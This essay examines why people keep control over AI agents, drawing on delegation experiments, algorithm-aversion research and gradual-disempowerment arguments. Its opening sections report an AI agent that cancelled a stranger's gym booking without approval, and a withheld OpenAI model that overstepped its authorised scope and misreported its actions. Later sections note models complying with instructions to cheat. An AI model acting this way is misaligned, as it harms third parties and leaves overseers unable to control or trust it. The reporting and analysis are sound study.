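The Australian whose agent interfered with a gym's waiting list lost control over means rather than ends. The Indian Express' *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) identifies him as Andrew Bird, head of AI at an Australian firm. He was trying out OpenClaw, software that lets an AI model, in this case Anthropic's Claude, act on a computer. He wanted it to book classes that filled up quickly.

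Bird was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked his AI agent whether he could move up. According to the messages in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, the agent found that nothing stopped one member from cancelling another's reservation. It tested this on the person at the top of the list, and the cancellation went through, moving Bird up to third. When he told the agent to put the person back, it replied that it couldn't. ASD (2026), the Australian agency responsible for cybersecurity, said the agent had achieved the task the user requested, but in a way he hadn't explicitly approved.

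Bird would almost certainly have refused if the agent had asked him first, since he tried to reverse the cancellation once he learned of it. If the agent had been required to ask before changing anyone else's booking, answering would have taken him a few seconds. This is close to the ideal case for a veto, with a high catch rate and a tiny r. But one incident doesn't show how often agents do such things. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) groups it with a series of cases in which agents resorted to hacking and deception during controlled tests.

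A decision by OpenAI the following month is better evidence that the problem isn't confined to hobbyists' software. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company dropped Astra's planned October launch after internal tests. The model tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform without checking back for instructions, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model had improved in one respect, being less inclined to give up when a task became hard.

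The persistence that gets an agent through a confusing web form is dangerous when the obstacle is somebody else's reservation, so greater persistence may bring more overreach unless developers also train the agent to respect limits. OpenAI's tests show that a more capable model can be worse at staying within its mandate, though they don't show how the agents on sale behave, because OpenAI withheld the model. The model's inaccurate reporting is a particular problem for review. The gym agent told Bird frankly what it had done, but a reviewer who relies on a false account will approve actions she would have stopped, which lowers her catch rate however careful she is.

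### Other practical reasons, and when they lapse

Ruth may also want control because she knows things that the agent doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a robot that knew exactly what a human wanted could choose a course that she knows to be disastrous, if it lacked some fact that she has. Ruth knows, for instance, that when her brother-in-law suggests a quick lunch before a flight, it will last three hours. In the off-switch game, the robot can learn what the human wants only from her decision, which the paper presents as an important limitation. Ruth doesn't need a veto for facts that she can tell the agent in advance, or that it can learn by reading her calendar or asking her at the right moment. She still has reason to keep one for facts that she wouldn't think to mention until she saw the proposal.

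Control is more valuable when a step can't be undone, because the loss is larger. Suppose Ruth could undo a bad ticket swap for $2. The expected loss from bad swaps would fall from $6 to $0.40, and the gain from review would be 0.4 × 0.5 − 8 × 0.03, or −$0.04, so she should let the agent act and correct it afterwards. According to The Indian Express, a guide to agent adoption co-written by Stefano Puntoni, a marketing professor at Wharton, lists pausing an agent and reversing its actions among the ways people can stay in control of it. A reverse button lets Ruth skip approval only if she notices the mistake in time and its effects can still be undone. She could recall a payment that the bank hasn't sent yet, but not a rude note that the landlord has already read.

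Another reason for keeping a human in charge is to have someone to hold responsible. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* explains that three Australian offences cover conduct like that in the gym case, and that all three require proof that a person knew the access or change was unauthorised. Bird had only asked about moving up a list, and no reports mention any charges. If he had approved the cancellation, a person would have had that knowledge, which would have helped the member who lost a place but exposed Bird to prosecution. Responsibility is therefore a practical reason mainly for people affected by an agent's actions and for companies that must show who decided what, since a user who thinks only of her own interests may prefer not to know.

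Responsibility stops being a reason for human approval if someone else will reliably answer for the damage, such as an insurer or the company that runs the agent. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, discusses the A-corp, a corporate form that would have assets and a human owner. The injured party would then have somebody to sue even if no human approved the harmful step. Approval also adds little if the approver has no real chance to understand what she is approving, because she can take the blame but can't prevent the harm.

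People also worry about losing skills they no longer use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's in Charge?* that losing a skill doesn't always mean losing power. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is no worse off in the respects they care about. The loss matters when people need the skill to see their situation accurately, judge what they value, or act on those values. Ruth may also need it when the agent breaks down and when she reviews its work. If years without booking a trip cut her catch rate from 50% to 20%, the gain from reviewing a ticket swap drops from $2.76 to $0.96, before subtracting the cost of her time. She could keep the skill by booking one trip in ten herself, or let it go if she will never need it again.

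Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that users were handing over judgements they might later wish they had made themselves. In some conversations, users repeatedly asked for romantic messages, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, and appeared to send them almost unchanged. Some users who sent AI-drafted messages later expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me". Severe problems were rare. The most common, a risk that the user would come to hold distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Because the study looked at single conversations, it can't show whether users' skills declined over time.

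In the same study, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, which does not fit neatly with the view that people cling to control for no good reason. Some people may simply like to defer. Handing over a decision may also feel better at the time than it does later, in which case a company that designs its agent around immediate satisfaction will give people less control than they would want on reflection.

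### How delegation makes cheating easier

When Bird asked whether he could move up the list, he named a goal but not a method. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied what people do with that kind of vagueness. In the basic task, participants rolled a die in private ten times, reported each number and earned one US cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying.

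The researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to delegate the reporting to a machine. Some of those who delegated specified what the machine should report for each face of the die. Others chose one of three sets of example reports to train it on. The rest turned a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

| How people reported | Share who were honest |
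|---|---|
| Did it themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number | about 75% |
| Chose training examples | about 50% |
| Set a goal on a dial | about 15% |

Honesty fell as the instructions became less explicit. Köbis and colleagues argue that this is because cheating feels less wrong to people who never have to spell out the lie. In a further study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were almost the same, so the pattern doesn't depend on forcing people to use a machine.

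The team then let 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both human and AI agents, and recruited 975 others to act as the human agents. The team found no evidence in this task that people asked AI agents to cheat more than they asked human agents. When the instructions called for cheating on every roll, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in 98% of cases and Llama 3.3 in 79%. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of such instructions across this task and a similar one about declaring income for tax, although refusing cost them money. Warnings added to the AI's instructions generally reduced compliance. The most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message. Using such specific bans requires somebody to foresee each form of cheating.

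These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the compliance rates may not hold for current agents. The finding about people depends less on the model, because the dial made cheating easier before any language model was involved. It gives Ruth a practical reason to keep control of the means if she wants to behave honestly and knows she may be tempted. Delegation works well for someone who is happy to cheat, and the reason to object lies with those it harms, which in the tax task was the Red Cross, the recipient of the tax. After both delegating and doing the task themselves, 74% of participants in each of the two tasks said they would rather do it themselves in future. That included most of those who had cheated, so a guilty conscience can't be the whole explanation.

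### Sensible handovers that add up badly

Every reason so far concerns one delegation at a time. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that even if each delegation is sensible, all of them together could leave people with little influence over their societies. This could happen without any AI system seizing power or disobeying.

Their argument starts with two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. One is that people deliberately influence them, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. The less obvious reason is that these systems need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. For more than a century, about 60% of American GDP has gone to labour. If AI does most of this work more cheaply, governments and firms can function without the people who used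 to do it, and have less reason to look after them. A state funded by taxes on AI profits doesn't depend on its citizens' work, much as some oil states don't.

Competition drives the process. A firm that insists on human approval for its AI's decisions will lose ground to rivals that don't, and a country that relies on human officials and officers may fall behind one that relies on AI. People also can't count on one part of society to correct another. If governments tax AI companies and share out the money, citizens become dependent on the state just as the state comes to depend less on them. Companies can also use their new wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of further automation.

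Choices that are sensible for each person can add up to a bad result for everyone. Suppose that each of 1,000 people can gain $10 by handing over a decision, but each handover makes all 1,000 lose influence worth two cents each. Whatever the others do, anyone who hands over is $9.98 better off than if they hadn't. But if everyone hands over, each person gains $10 and loses $20 worth of influence, leaving them $10 worse off than if no one had.

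In this example, the argument gives Ruth hardly any practical reason to keep making her own decisions, because refusing would save each person two cents and cost her $10. But it gives the thousand people a good reason to want a rule that binds them all. Kulveit and colleagues suggest such rules, including mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and higher taxes on revenue from AI, but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. The more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and countries that adopt it alone may lose out to those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

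In the essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one critic doubts that gradual disempowerment would affect everyone. People may lose their wages, but some will still own capital, and AI that works as intended can invest it for them. If AI systems earned income, governments could tax it. On this view, the convincing versions of the story either require AI with aims of its own or end with a small group of people holding most of the power. The critic guesses that each of these outcomes is ten times more likely than one in which all humans lose power even though their AI is aligned, meaning that it does what people want.

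This is a strong objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, but it doesn't help someone who owns no shares in an AI company, because she loses her influence whether it goes to machines or to a few hundred owners. Ownership may not give the owners control either. Britain's tax authority, for example, collects revenue in the name of the King, who has no say in how the government spends it.

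The essay also questions whether handing over decisions would be bad at all, since humans are selfish and often incompetent, and it might be a grave mistake not to let a well-aligned AI take over. This is the same argument as for the toddler's off switch, applied to a whole civilisation. The formula for fallible humans partly supports it, because a veto is worth less when the agent has less doubt about what people want and the people judge badly. But the conclusion holds only if the AI's aims match ours. People would have to know this before giving up the means to correct the AI, and an agent's confidence about what people want isn't evidence that its aims match theirs.

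A further objection is that a gradual process gives people time to notice it and respond, with help from AI. This is reasonable for the early stages, when voters and workers still have leverage, but weaker for later stages, because the process erodes that leverage. Citizens can more easily pass a law on human oversight while the government still needs their taxes and their work.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse, such as wealth that buys influence, but none that slows it. Jedlička argues that people respond to what they think is happening, as when bank customers cause a collapse by expecting one. If enough people come to see AI as a threat to their influence, they will organise against it, and the result may be conflict or a reversal rather than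 a steady loss of influence. Jedlička thinks the reaction itself could be the most disruptive part, so resistance does not guarantee a good outcome.

If Jedlička is right, people's widespread wish for human control is one of the things that could stop gradual disempowerment. It would then be a mistake to talk them out of that wish by arguing that they would never let disempowerment happen.

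## How to measure the value people put on deciding for themselves

Once Ruth's agent gets only one ticket swap in a hundred wrong, each review leaves her about $0.15 worse off and takes perhaps a minute of her time, worth another $0.33. If she knows this and still wants to approve every swap, she is giving up about $0.48 per swap to keep control. The expected gain a person gives up to keep control is called the control premium.

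Behaviour alone seldom reveals a control premium so clearly. Someone who watches Ruth review tickets can't tell whether she likes having the last word or greatly overestimates how many bad swaps she catches. Economists have devised experiments to separate these explanations. In most of them, people choose between deciding for themselves and letting another person decide, which affects what the results imply about AI.

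### Pricing control without asking about it

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013) describes an experiment in which a principal and an agent, both human, had a joint project. Whoever was in charge chose between two versions of it, one of which usually paid the principal more and the other the agent. That person also chose an effort level, a number up to 100 that set the percentage chance that the project would succeed. Higher numbers cost more points. No skill was involved, so principals couldn't overrate their own.

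The principal started out in charge and stated the lowest effort at which she would let the agent take over. The agent had already committed to an effort level that she couldn't see. If it reached her minimum, he took charge, and if not, she stayed in charge. It was in her interest to state her true minimum, because a higher one would sometimes leave her in control when she would rather hand over, and a lower one would sometimes make her hand over when she would rather not. Her minimum was therefore the effort level at which she found keeping control and handing it over equally good. It didn't depend on how hard she expected the agent to try, as her answer would have if she had simply been asked whether she wanted to hand over.

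In one of the ten games, success paid the principal 220 points under her preferred version and 190 under the agent's, and failure paid her 100. Suppose she would choose an effort of 60, which costs 36 points. If she keeps control, she has a 60% chance of 184 points and a 40% chance of 64, which is 136 on average. If the agent takes over with an effort of 40 and chooses his preferred version, she has a 40% chance of 190 and a 60% chance of 100, which is also 136 on average. A principal who cared only about her average payoff would set her minimum at 40. If she sets it at 65, she is treating delegation that would pay 158.5 points on average as no better than keeping control, which pays 136.

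Most people dislike risk, so they don't judge a lottery by its average payoff alone. Bartling and colleagues therefore compared certainty equivalents. A lottery's certainty equivalent is the sure payment a person finds as good as the lottery. If someone would swap a 50% chance of $100 for a sure $45 but not for any less, her certainty equivalent is $45.

In the second part of the session, each principal stated her certainty equivalents for 20 lotteries, a control lottery and a delegation lottery from each game. The control lottery was the one she would have faced if she had stayed in charge. The delegation lottery was the one she would have faced if the agent had just met her minimum and picked his own version. The researchers shuffled the lotteries and didn't tell her that they came from her own earlier decisions. For each lottery, a computer drew a random sure payment. She would receive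 the payment if it was at least as high as the value she had stated, and would otherwise play the lottery, so again she did best by being honest.

She had already treated the two arrangements as equally good when one of them came with control, so

certainty equivalent of control lottery + intrinsic value of control = certainty equivalent of delegation lottery

and the intrinsic value of control is the second certainty equivalent minus the first. If control is worth nothing in itself, the two should be equal. In fact, principals valued the delegation lotteries 16.7% more on average. If a principal's control lottery was worth 120 points to her, for example, a delegation lottery worth 16.7% more would be worth 140. Being in charge must have made up the other 20 points, or 1.20 Swiss francs at the experiment's exchange rate.

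The average value placed on control was positive in all ten games. Of the 69 principals, 83% put a positive value on control and 16% a negative one. The gap between the control and delegation lotteries shrinks to 7.1% when measured by average payoffs instead of certainty equivalents. This is probably because the good and bad outcomes are further apart in the control lotteries, so people who dislike risk discount them more.

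### Stakes, shared interests and rival explanations

Five of the games were copies of the other five with all payoffs and costs doubled. Doubling the stakes roughly doubled the value principals put on control, so to keep control they gave up something closer to a share of the stakes than a small fixed fee.

They also valued control more when the agent's interests were close to their own. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people enjoy making decisions that are also good for the agent more than ones that go against somebody else's interests. Ruth has more reason to watch an agent that earns commission than one that doesn't, but that reason is instrumental. The method removes it, because the lotteries already include whatever a principal loses when the agent picks his own version.

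Principals who were more averse to losses in a separate test didn't value control more, which suggests that they weren't treating control as a possession they hated to lose. And 91% of principals would pay nothing to roll the dice that determined their own payoffs. This suggests that the value they put on control didn't come from the illusion of control, in which people think they have better luck when they take part personally.

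The gap grew by 4.5 percentage points for every ten points a principal added to the minimum effort she required of the agent. This is the opposite of the pattern we would expect if spite produced the gap. A principal stayed in charge only if the agent's effort fell below her minimum, so she might have planned to punish him by making little effort herself, which would make her control lottery worse. The gap should then be largest where she had asked for very little and the agent hadn't managed even that.

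The task is complicated, so principals may also have been confused. But they had to pass a test on the instructions, and the screen showed them both lotteries side by side and let them revise their choices. Their minimums also rose, as they should, when the best minimum for a money-maximiser rose, by 0.74 points for each point.

The experiment can't separate wanting to be in charge from not wanting to be under someone else's control. A principal who delegates gives up control and becomes subject to the agent's decision, so the 16.7% covers both.

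### Betting on oneself

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, used a simpler task, in which skill did matter. Participants looked briefly at quiz questions that they or a partner would answer later, and estimated the chance that each would be answered correctly. They then chose repeatedly between two bets. One paid $20 if they answered a particular question correctly, and the other paid $20 if their partner answered a different one correctly. Since the prize was the same, anyone who only wanted money should have chosen the bet they thought more likely to pay.

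By their own estimates, participants should have bet on themselves in 56.4% of the choices, but they did so in 64.9%. The average participant gave up 8% to 15% of her expected earnings from the bets.

In a working paper with the same title, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) report a smaller gap for their main sessions, where participants saw their own estimates on the screen as they chose. They bet on themselves 59.9% of the time, although by their own estimates this was the better bet only 56.3% of the time. The rate of 64.9% comes from 22 people who chose between the questions without estimating probabilities. People seem less willing to pay for control when they can see that they are choosing the worse bet.

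The working paper also shows that overconfidence can easily look like a love of control. The researchers drew the pairs of questions at random, so people with accurate beliefs would have bet on themselves half the time. In the main sessions, participants did so more often. About two-thirds of the excess came from overestimating their chances relative to the partner's, and only the remaining third was a control premium.

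The range of 8% to 15% reflects uncertainty about how much each participant would give up for control. Suppose a participant bets on herself when her chances are equal to her partner's, but bets on him when his are 20 points better. She might be willing to give up anything from zero to 20 points. One estimate takes the midpoint, 10 points, and the other assumes zero unless she took a worse bet at some point. The second, more cautious estimate gives an average premium of 8%, but 45 of the 69 people whose choices were consistent had no premium, while 18 accepted worse odds to rely on themselves and six accepted worse odds to avoid it.

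### People who pay not to choose

In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) removed the practical benefit of choosing. Each participant first made ten choices between two lotteries. One lottery stayed the same, while a computer adjusted the top prize of the other in response to her answers until she liked both equally. The researchers then asked whether she or an anonymous stranger should choose between those two lotteries. Choosing sometimes cost her money and sometimes earned her a bonus. Because she liked the lotteries equally, choosing couldn't get her a better result, so anything she paid was for the choice itself.

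The method depends on people being indifferent between the two lotteries. Among the 743 participants who made the choice themselves, 49.3% took one lottery and 50.7% the other, as expected if they were indifferent.

Of 1,422 online participants, 53.8% would pay to choose, 27.1% would pay to have the stranger choose, and 19.1% would pay nothing either way. Those who wanted to choose would give up 14% of the lottery's expected value on average, and those who wanted the stranger to choose would give up 9%. Across all participants, the average premium for choosing was 5%. A company misled by this average might assume that everyone has a mild taste for control and make every user approve every action. That would impose on about a quarter of these people something they would pay to avoid.

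The experiment doesn't show why they would pay. Freundt and colleagues note that some people may like leaving things to chance, and a stranger's choice is as unpredictable as a lottery. People may also want to avoid responsibility, at least when the choice affects others. Bartling and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which some people handed over a choice between a fair and an unfair division of money, even though nobody could punish them.

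Freundt and colleagues also gave participants standard psychological questionnaires on how much control they felt they had over their lives and how much they wanted. The answers didn't predict how much participants would pay to choose for themselves. So in polls on human control over AI, the people who agree strongly that control matters may not be the ones who would give something up for it.

### Power, self-reliance or freedom from interference

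A person who pays to be in charge may want power over others, want to rely on herself, or object to other people interfering. How she would treat an AI agent depends on her motive. Someone who wants power gets little of it from overruling software, and someone who resents interference may not see software as interfering.

The evidence that people value control because they want power is weak. Principals valued control least when their interests clashed with the agent's. If they had wanted power, they should have valued it most then, since many political scientists think power means getting one's way against opposition. Some participants in the quiz also paid to bet on themselves, even though they had no power over their partners. A wish for self-reliance fits their behaviour better, because all they gained was that their earnings depended on their own answers.

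Freundt and colleagues tested for interference in a further experiment with 195 people, in which a coin toss instead of a stranger chose between the lotteries if the participant didn't. The average premium fell from 67 points to 33. If people had only wanted to make the choice themselves, it shouldn't have mattered what the alternative was, so part of the premium seems to come from not wanting another person to decide for them. Among the 97 participants who had made the most consistent choices, the premium in the coin experiment was 15 points, too small to distinguish from zero in a group of that size.

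The coin result isn't conclusive, because some people may feel that they lose control to the coin, while others may feel that they have chosen to gamble and are still in charge. The remaining premium could also reflect a dislike of leaving things to chance.

| Experiment | What people keep | Alternative | Average premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartling and colleagues | Choice of project and effort | Another participant decides | 16.7% |
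| Owens and colleagues | Pay that depends on their own answer | Pay depends on a partner's answer | 8–15% |
| Freundt and colleagues | Choice between equally good lotteries | A stranger chooses | 5% |
| Freundt and colleagues | Choice between equally good lotteries | A coin decides | about 2.4% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because each experiment measures the premium against a somewhat different total. Still, the premium is smaller in the experiments that rule out more of the other motives for keeping control. Freundt and colleagues think their figure is lower than the earlier ones partly because their method excludes more of the influence of practical benefits and people's dislike of unknown odds. But the tasks also differ, and people may enjoy running a project more than picking a lottery.

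### When the delegate is an AI

People who refuse to hand a decision to an AI may also be unwilling to hand it to another person. To find out, researchers have to offer them a human delegate as well. Suppose Ruth would let an AI agent manage her savings only if it earned her $200 a year more than she could earn herself, and would let a human adviser do so only if he earned her $300 more. She is reluctant to use the AI, but not because it is an AI, since she would be even more reluctant to use the adviser.

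*Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two laboratory experiments, with real money at stake, that measured each participant's willingness to delegate to an AI agent and, separately, to a human one. In one experiment, participants made hiring decisions, which involve judging people. In the other, they made forecasts, which involve analysis. The experiments also differed in the nature and number of the decisions.

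Participants delegated too little to both the AI and the human, even after learning that both performed better than they did. They were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human, which is the opposite of algorithm aversion. Someone who saw only the AI half of the data would probably have diagnosed algorithm aversion, because participants turned down a superior algorithm.

A lending experiment in *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) had a similar result. Lenders were more willing to delegate their decision to an algorithm than to a human. But borrowers were less likely to repay when a lender had delegated the decision, especially to an algorithm. Borrowers explained that the lender hadn't put in much effort or been involved. Lenders who preferred the algorithm were therefore choosing the delegate that reduced repayment more. People can be better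 off making such a decision themselves, even if an algorithm would decide equally well, because the person on the other side cares who made it.

These results are strong evidence that people don't keep decisions from AI mainly because it is AI, at least for tasks like these. They are weaker evidence that people value deciding for its own sake. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf suggest that a general preference for autonomy may explain the reluctance, but overconfidence would also make people underuse every delegate, human or not. People who are told that an agent outperforms them may not believe it. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf's earlier study, *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, varied how much participants gained or lost by ceding control to an algorithm. Information about the algorithm's performance made people more willing to rely on it at some of these amounts, so beliefs explain at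 least some of the reluctance. A cleaner test would use the method of Freundt and colleagues with an AI in place of the stranger, since nobody can be overconfident about choosing between two things she likes equally.

TWI's *trust in interactions with ai systems*, a summary of research at a Swiss economics institute, reports that most participants choosing between lotteries were happy from the start to delegate to an algorithm that picked the highest average payoff. Clearly fewer would delegate to one that tried to predict what they themselves would choose, and dissatisfaction with its choices wasn't the main reason. This is a problem for makers of personal agents, who hope users will trust an agent more as it learns their tastes. Perhaps people object to an algorithm that tries to decide as they would but not to one that only calculates, or perhaps they just found the first algorithm easier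 to understand.

If people are reluctant to delegate to anyone, human or AI, a company whose customers won't let its AI agent act alone shouldn't expect to win them over by adding human staff to do the same job. It would do better to let customers keep the decisions they care about. But the participants in these experiments were giving up their own decisions, so the results don't show that patients would rather have an algorithm than a doctor, or explain why people asking for advice often want it from a person.

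### From laboratory stakes to agents in use

The sums in all these experiments were small. The largest prize in any of Bartling and colleagues' games was 560 points, about 34 francs. The premium doubled with the stakes, which they take as a sign that it could be substantial outside the laboratory. They may be right, but a doubling between two small sums is weak evidence about large ones. If the premium stayed at 16.7%, someone choosing a $400,000 house would give up $66,800 to avoid having an equally good one chosen for her.

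Freundt and colleagues repeated their experiment with students in a Swiss laboratory, with considerably more money at stake. The average premium was 43 points, compared with 67 online, a difference that could be due to chance. The preference therefore persisted at higher stakes, but half of the students would pay nothing to choose or would pay not to choose. The other half would pay to choose, but offered less than a dollar on average.

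A bigger difficulty is that participants made only a few quick decisions, whereas a personal agent may make hundreds a month. Freundt and colleagues point out that if autonomy is like other goods, an extra choice may be worth less to someone who already has plenty. Ruth might pay 5% to make the first decision of the day and nothing to make the fortieth. If the premium were 5% of every sum at stake, she would give up $5, the value of a quarter of an hour of her time, to handle a $100 electricity bill herself, but she is glad to be rid of it. For the letter to her sister, 5% of the money at stake is nothing, yet that is the decision she most wants to keep.

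Experimenters use lotteries and points because they are easy to put a value on and have no personal meaning for participants. The results are therefore good evidence that many people value control for its own sake, but designers can't use them to work out which decisions matter to a particular user. People probably value control over household bills less than these results suggest, and control over love letters more.

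Most of the experiments also let people choose only between keeping the whole decision and handing it over. Ruth can let an agent act within a spending cap, approve its plan, or reverse what it has done, and she may value one of these almost as much as deciding everything herself. Offering people the choice may also create some of their demand for control, and an agent offers it every time it asks for permission. Freundt and colleagues acknowledge that they measured what people want once they have been offered the chance to delegate. A participant might have been happier if a stranger had picked her lottery without her ever being asked.

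A deployer could get more useful figures from its own users. After showing them the agent's record and what they had lost by reviewing its actions, it could offer them randomly chosen discounts for turning off approval, separately for each kind of task. It should do this only for actions that are safe without review. It should also offer some users a human assistant on the same terms, to see whether their reluctance has anything to do with AI. Ruth would probably give up approving ticket swaps for 50 cents each, but she might not accept any discount to give up approving her letters.

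## How to tell why people prefer a human helper

Ruth's father wants a surgeon rather than an AI to choose his operation. Wanting to make his own decisions can't explain this, because he gives up the decision either way. Participants in the hiring and forecasting experiments delegated more readily to an AI than to a person, so people don't prefer a human helper for everything. Whether the father's preference is rational depends on what he expects from the surgeon that he doesn't expect from the AI.

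### What people do after seeing an algorithm err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) popularized the term "algorithm aversion". Participants used application files to predict how well business students had done, and a statistical model made predictions from the same data. Some participants first saw 15 predictions by the model, by a human or by both, along with the true results, while others saw none. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's or the human's predictions in ten new cases, with $1 for each prediction that came close enough.

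In most versions, participants chose between the model and themselves, but in one, with 354 people, they chose between two helpers, the model and a stranger who had taken part earlier. Participants would have earned an average of $1.79 by choosing the model and $1.38 by choosing the stranger. Yet those who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even if they had seen it do better than the stranger.

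Thinking less of the model after seeing its errors can be reasonable. In another version, the task was to rank the 50 American states by their number of airline passengers. Participants who had seen no predictions expected the model to get about 30 ranks exactly right, but it got six, so anyone with that expectation should lower it after seeing the results. They also expected a human to get about 17 right, but humans got two. The mistake is to lower expectations of the model without also lowering expectations of humans.

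People also lost some confidence in a human stranger after seeing the stranger's predictions. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model was 3.30 among people who had seen no predictions and 2.86 among those who had seen only the model's. Confidence in the stranger was 3.11 among people who had seen no predictions and 2.79 among those who had seen only the stranger's. The two drops are similar, although only the drop in confidence in the model clearly changed whom people bet on.

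Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reports a later finding of Dietvorst's that helps to explain such choices. People tend to ask whether an algorithm will reach a target, when they should ask whether it will do better than the human. If Ruth's father wants a 95% success rate, he may turn down an AI that achieves 90% and end up with a surgeon who achieves 85%. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022), however, reports two experiments in which the aversion disappeared as the AI's errors became smaller or the human's became larger.

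People who haven't seen an algorithm err often give its advice more weight than advice from other people. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) had 202 people guess a man's weight from a photograph, advised them that he weighed 163 pounds, and let them guess again. Participants moved 45% of the way towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they thought it came from other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would therefore move to 152 in the first case and 149 in the second. The pattern was similar when participants predicted the chart positions of pop songs or how attractive someone would find a potential date. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the dating task, the researchers on average expected people to prefer human advice.

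In a further experiment, 88% of participants chose to have their pay based on an algorithm's estimate rather than another participant's. The two papers are compatible, because Dietvorst's participants who hadn't seen the model err also tended to favour it or were indifferent.

We can't learn much about surgeons from either paper, because the human in these experiments was usually an anonymous participant with no special skill. It's easy to justify preferring a model built by analysts to a stranger's guess. There is a better case for choosing an expert, but the expert may not use the algorithm's advice. Logg and colleagues gave forecasting advice to 70 US national security professionals. The professionals largely ignored it, whatever its source, and forecast less accurately than laypeople who had the algorithm's advice.

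### Which tasks people would rather leave to a human

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Jackson Lu of MIT and seven colleagues, combines the results of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, including the work of Dietvorst and Logg. Lu and colleagues propose that people prefer AI only if they both see it as more capable than a human at the task and don't see the task as needing personal treatment.

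They report preferences as d, the difference between the average responses to AI and to humans, in standard deviations. d was 0.27 in favour of AI when both conditions held, and 0.50 in favour of humans otherwise. If responses follow a bell curve, a random response to AI would be more favourable than a random response to a human about 58% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second. In both cases, many people lean the other way. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for detecting fraud and sorting large datasets, and resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis.

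The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives separate results for four groups of tasks, formed by splitting the ratings for each condition at the median. Positive numbers favour AI:

| | Little need for personal treatment | Great need for personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI capability rated high | 0.20 | −0.36 |
| AI capability rated low | −0.70 | −0.40 |

Capability makes a difference of 0.90 for impersonal tasks but almost none for personal ones. If this is right, making a medical AI more accurate probably won't be enough to win patients over.

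But coders, not participants, rated how capable AI was at each task and how much personal treatment the task needed, as MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* explains. A participant who turned down a highly rated AI may never have heard that it was good. People can also disagree about how personal a task is. A recruiter may see sorting job applications as impersonal, while the applicants see it as very personal. The framework therefore predicts which tasks people will resist giving to AI better than it explains why a particular person resists.

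Results also varied a lot within each group. Even for the tasks where people preferred AI on average, the supplement estimates that 80% of similar studies would give a d between −0.26 and 0.66, so some would find that people prefer humans. All the articles date from 2022 or earlier, when few people had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Another meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), combines 440 results and finds mild resistance to AI on average, with a d of about −0.2. It argues that resistance is changing fast and is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

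### The dispute over medical AI

One disagreement about method matters a good deal for Ruth's father. In *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) tested whether patients accept care from AI. Three of their experiments asked participants to compare two providers, X and Y, who would screen for skin cancer, assess a possible emergency or implant a pacemaker. X was always human. Y was another human for some participants and a computer for others, and Y's record was as good as X's, slightly better or much better. Participants answered on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers meant they preferred Y.

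Y was more popular when it had a better record, but it was less popular when it was a computer than when it was a human with the same record. Longoni and colleagues concluded that participants resisted medical AI even when they knew it performed better.

Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) drew a different conclusion from the same data in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*. In all six cases where the computer had the better record, its average score was above 4. For skin cancer screening, it was 4.64 when the computer was slightly better and 5.97 when it was much better. So participants preferred the more accurate computer to the less accurate human. Longoni's comparison had shown only that this preference was weaker than the preference for a more accurate human over a less accurate one.

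Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* that they had never claimed people always refuse AI. They argued that people see being a machine as a drawback in a provider, but weigh it against accuracy and price. Pezzo and Beckstead welcomed the clarification and warned that others could still cite the findings as evidence that people refuse AI outright.

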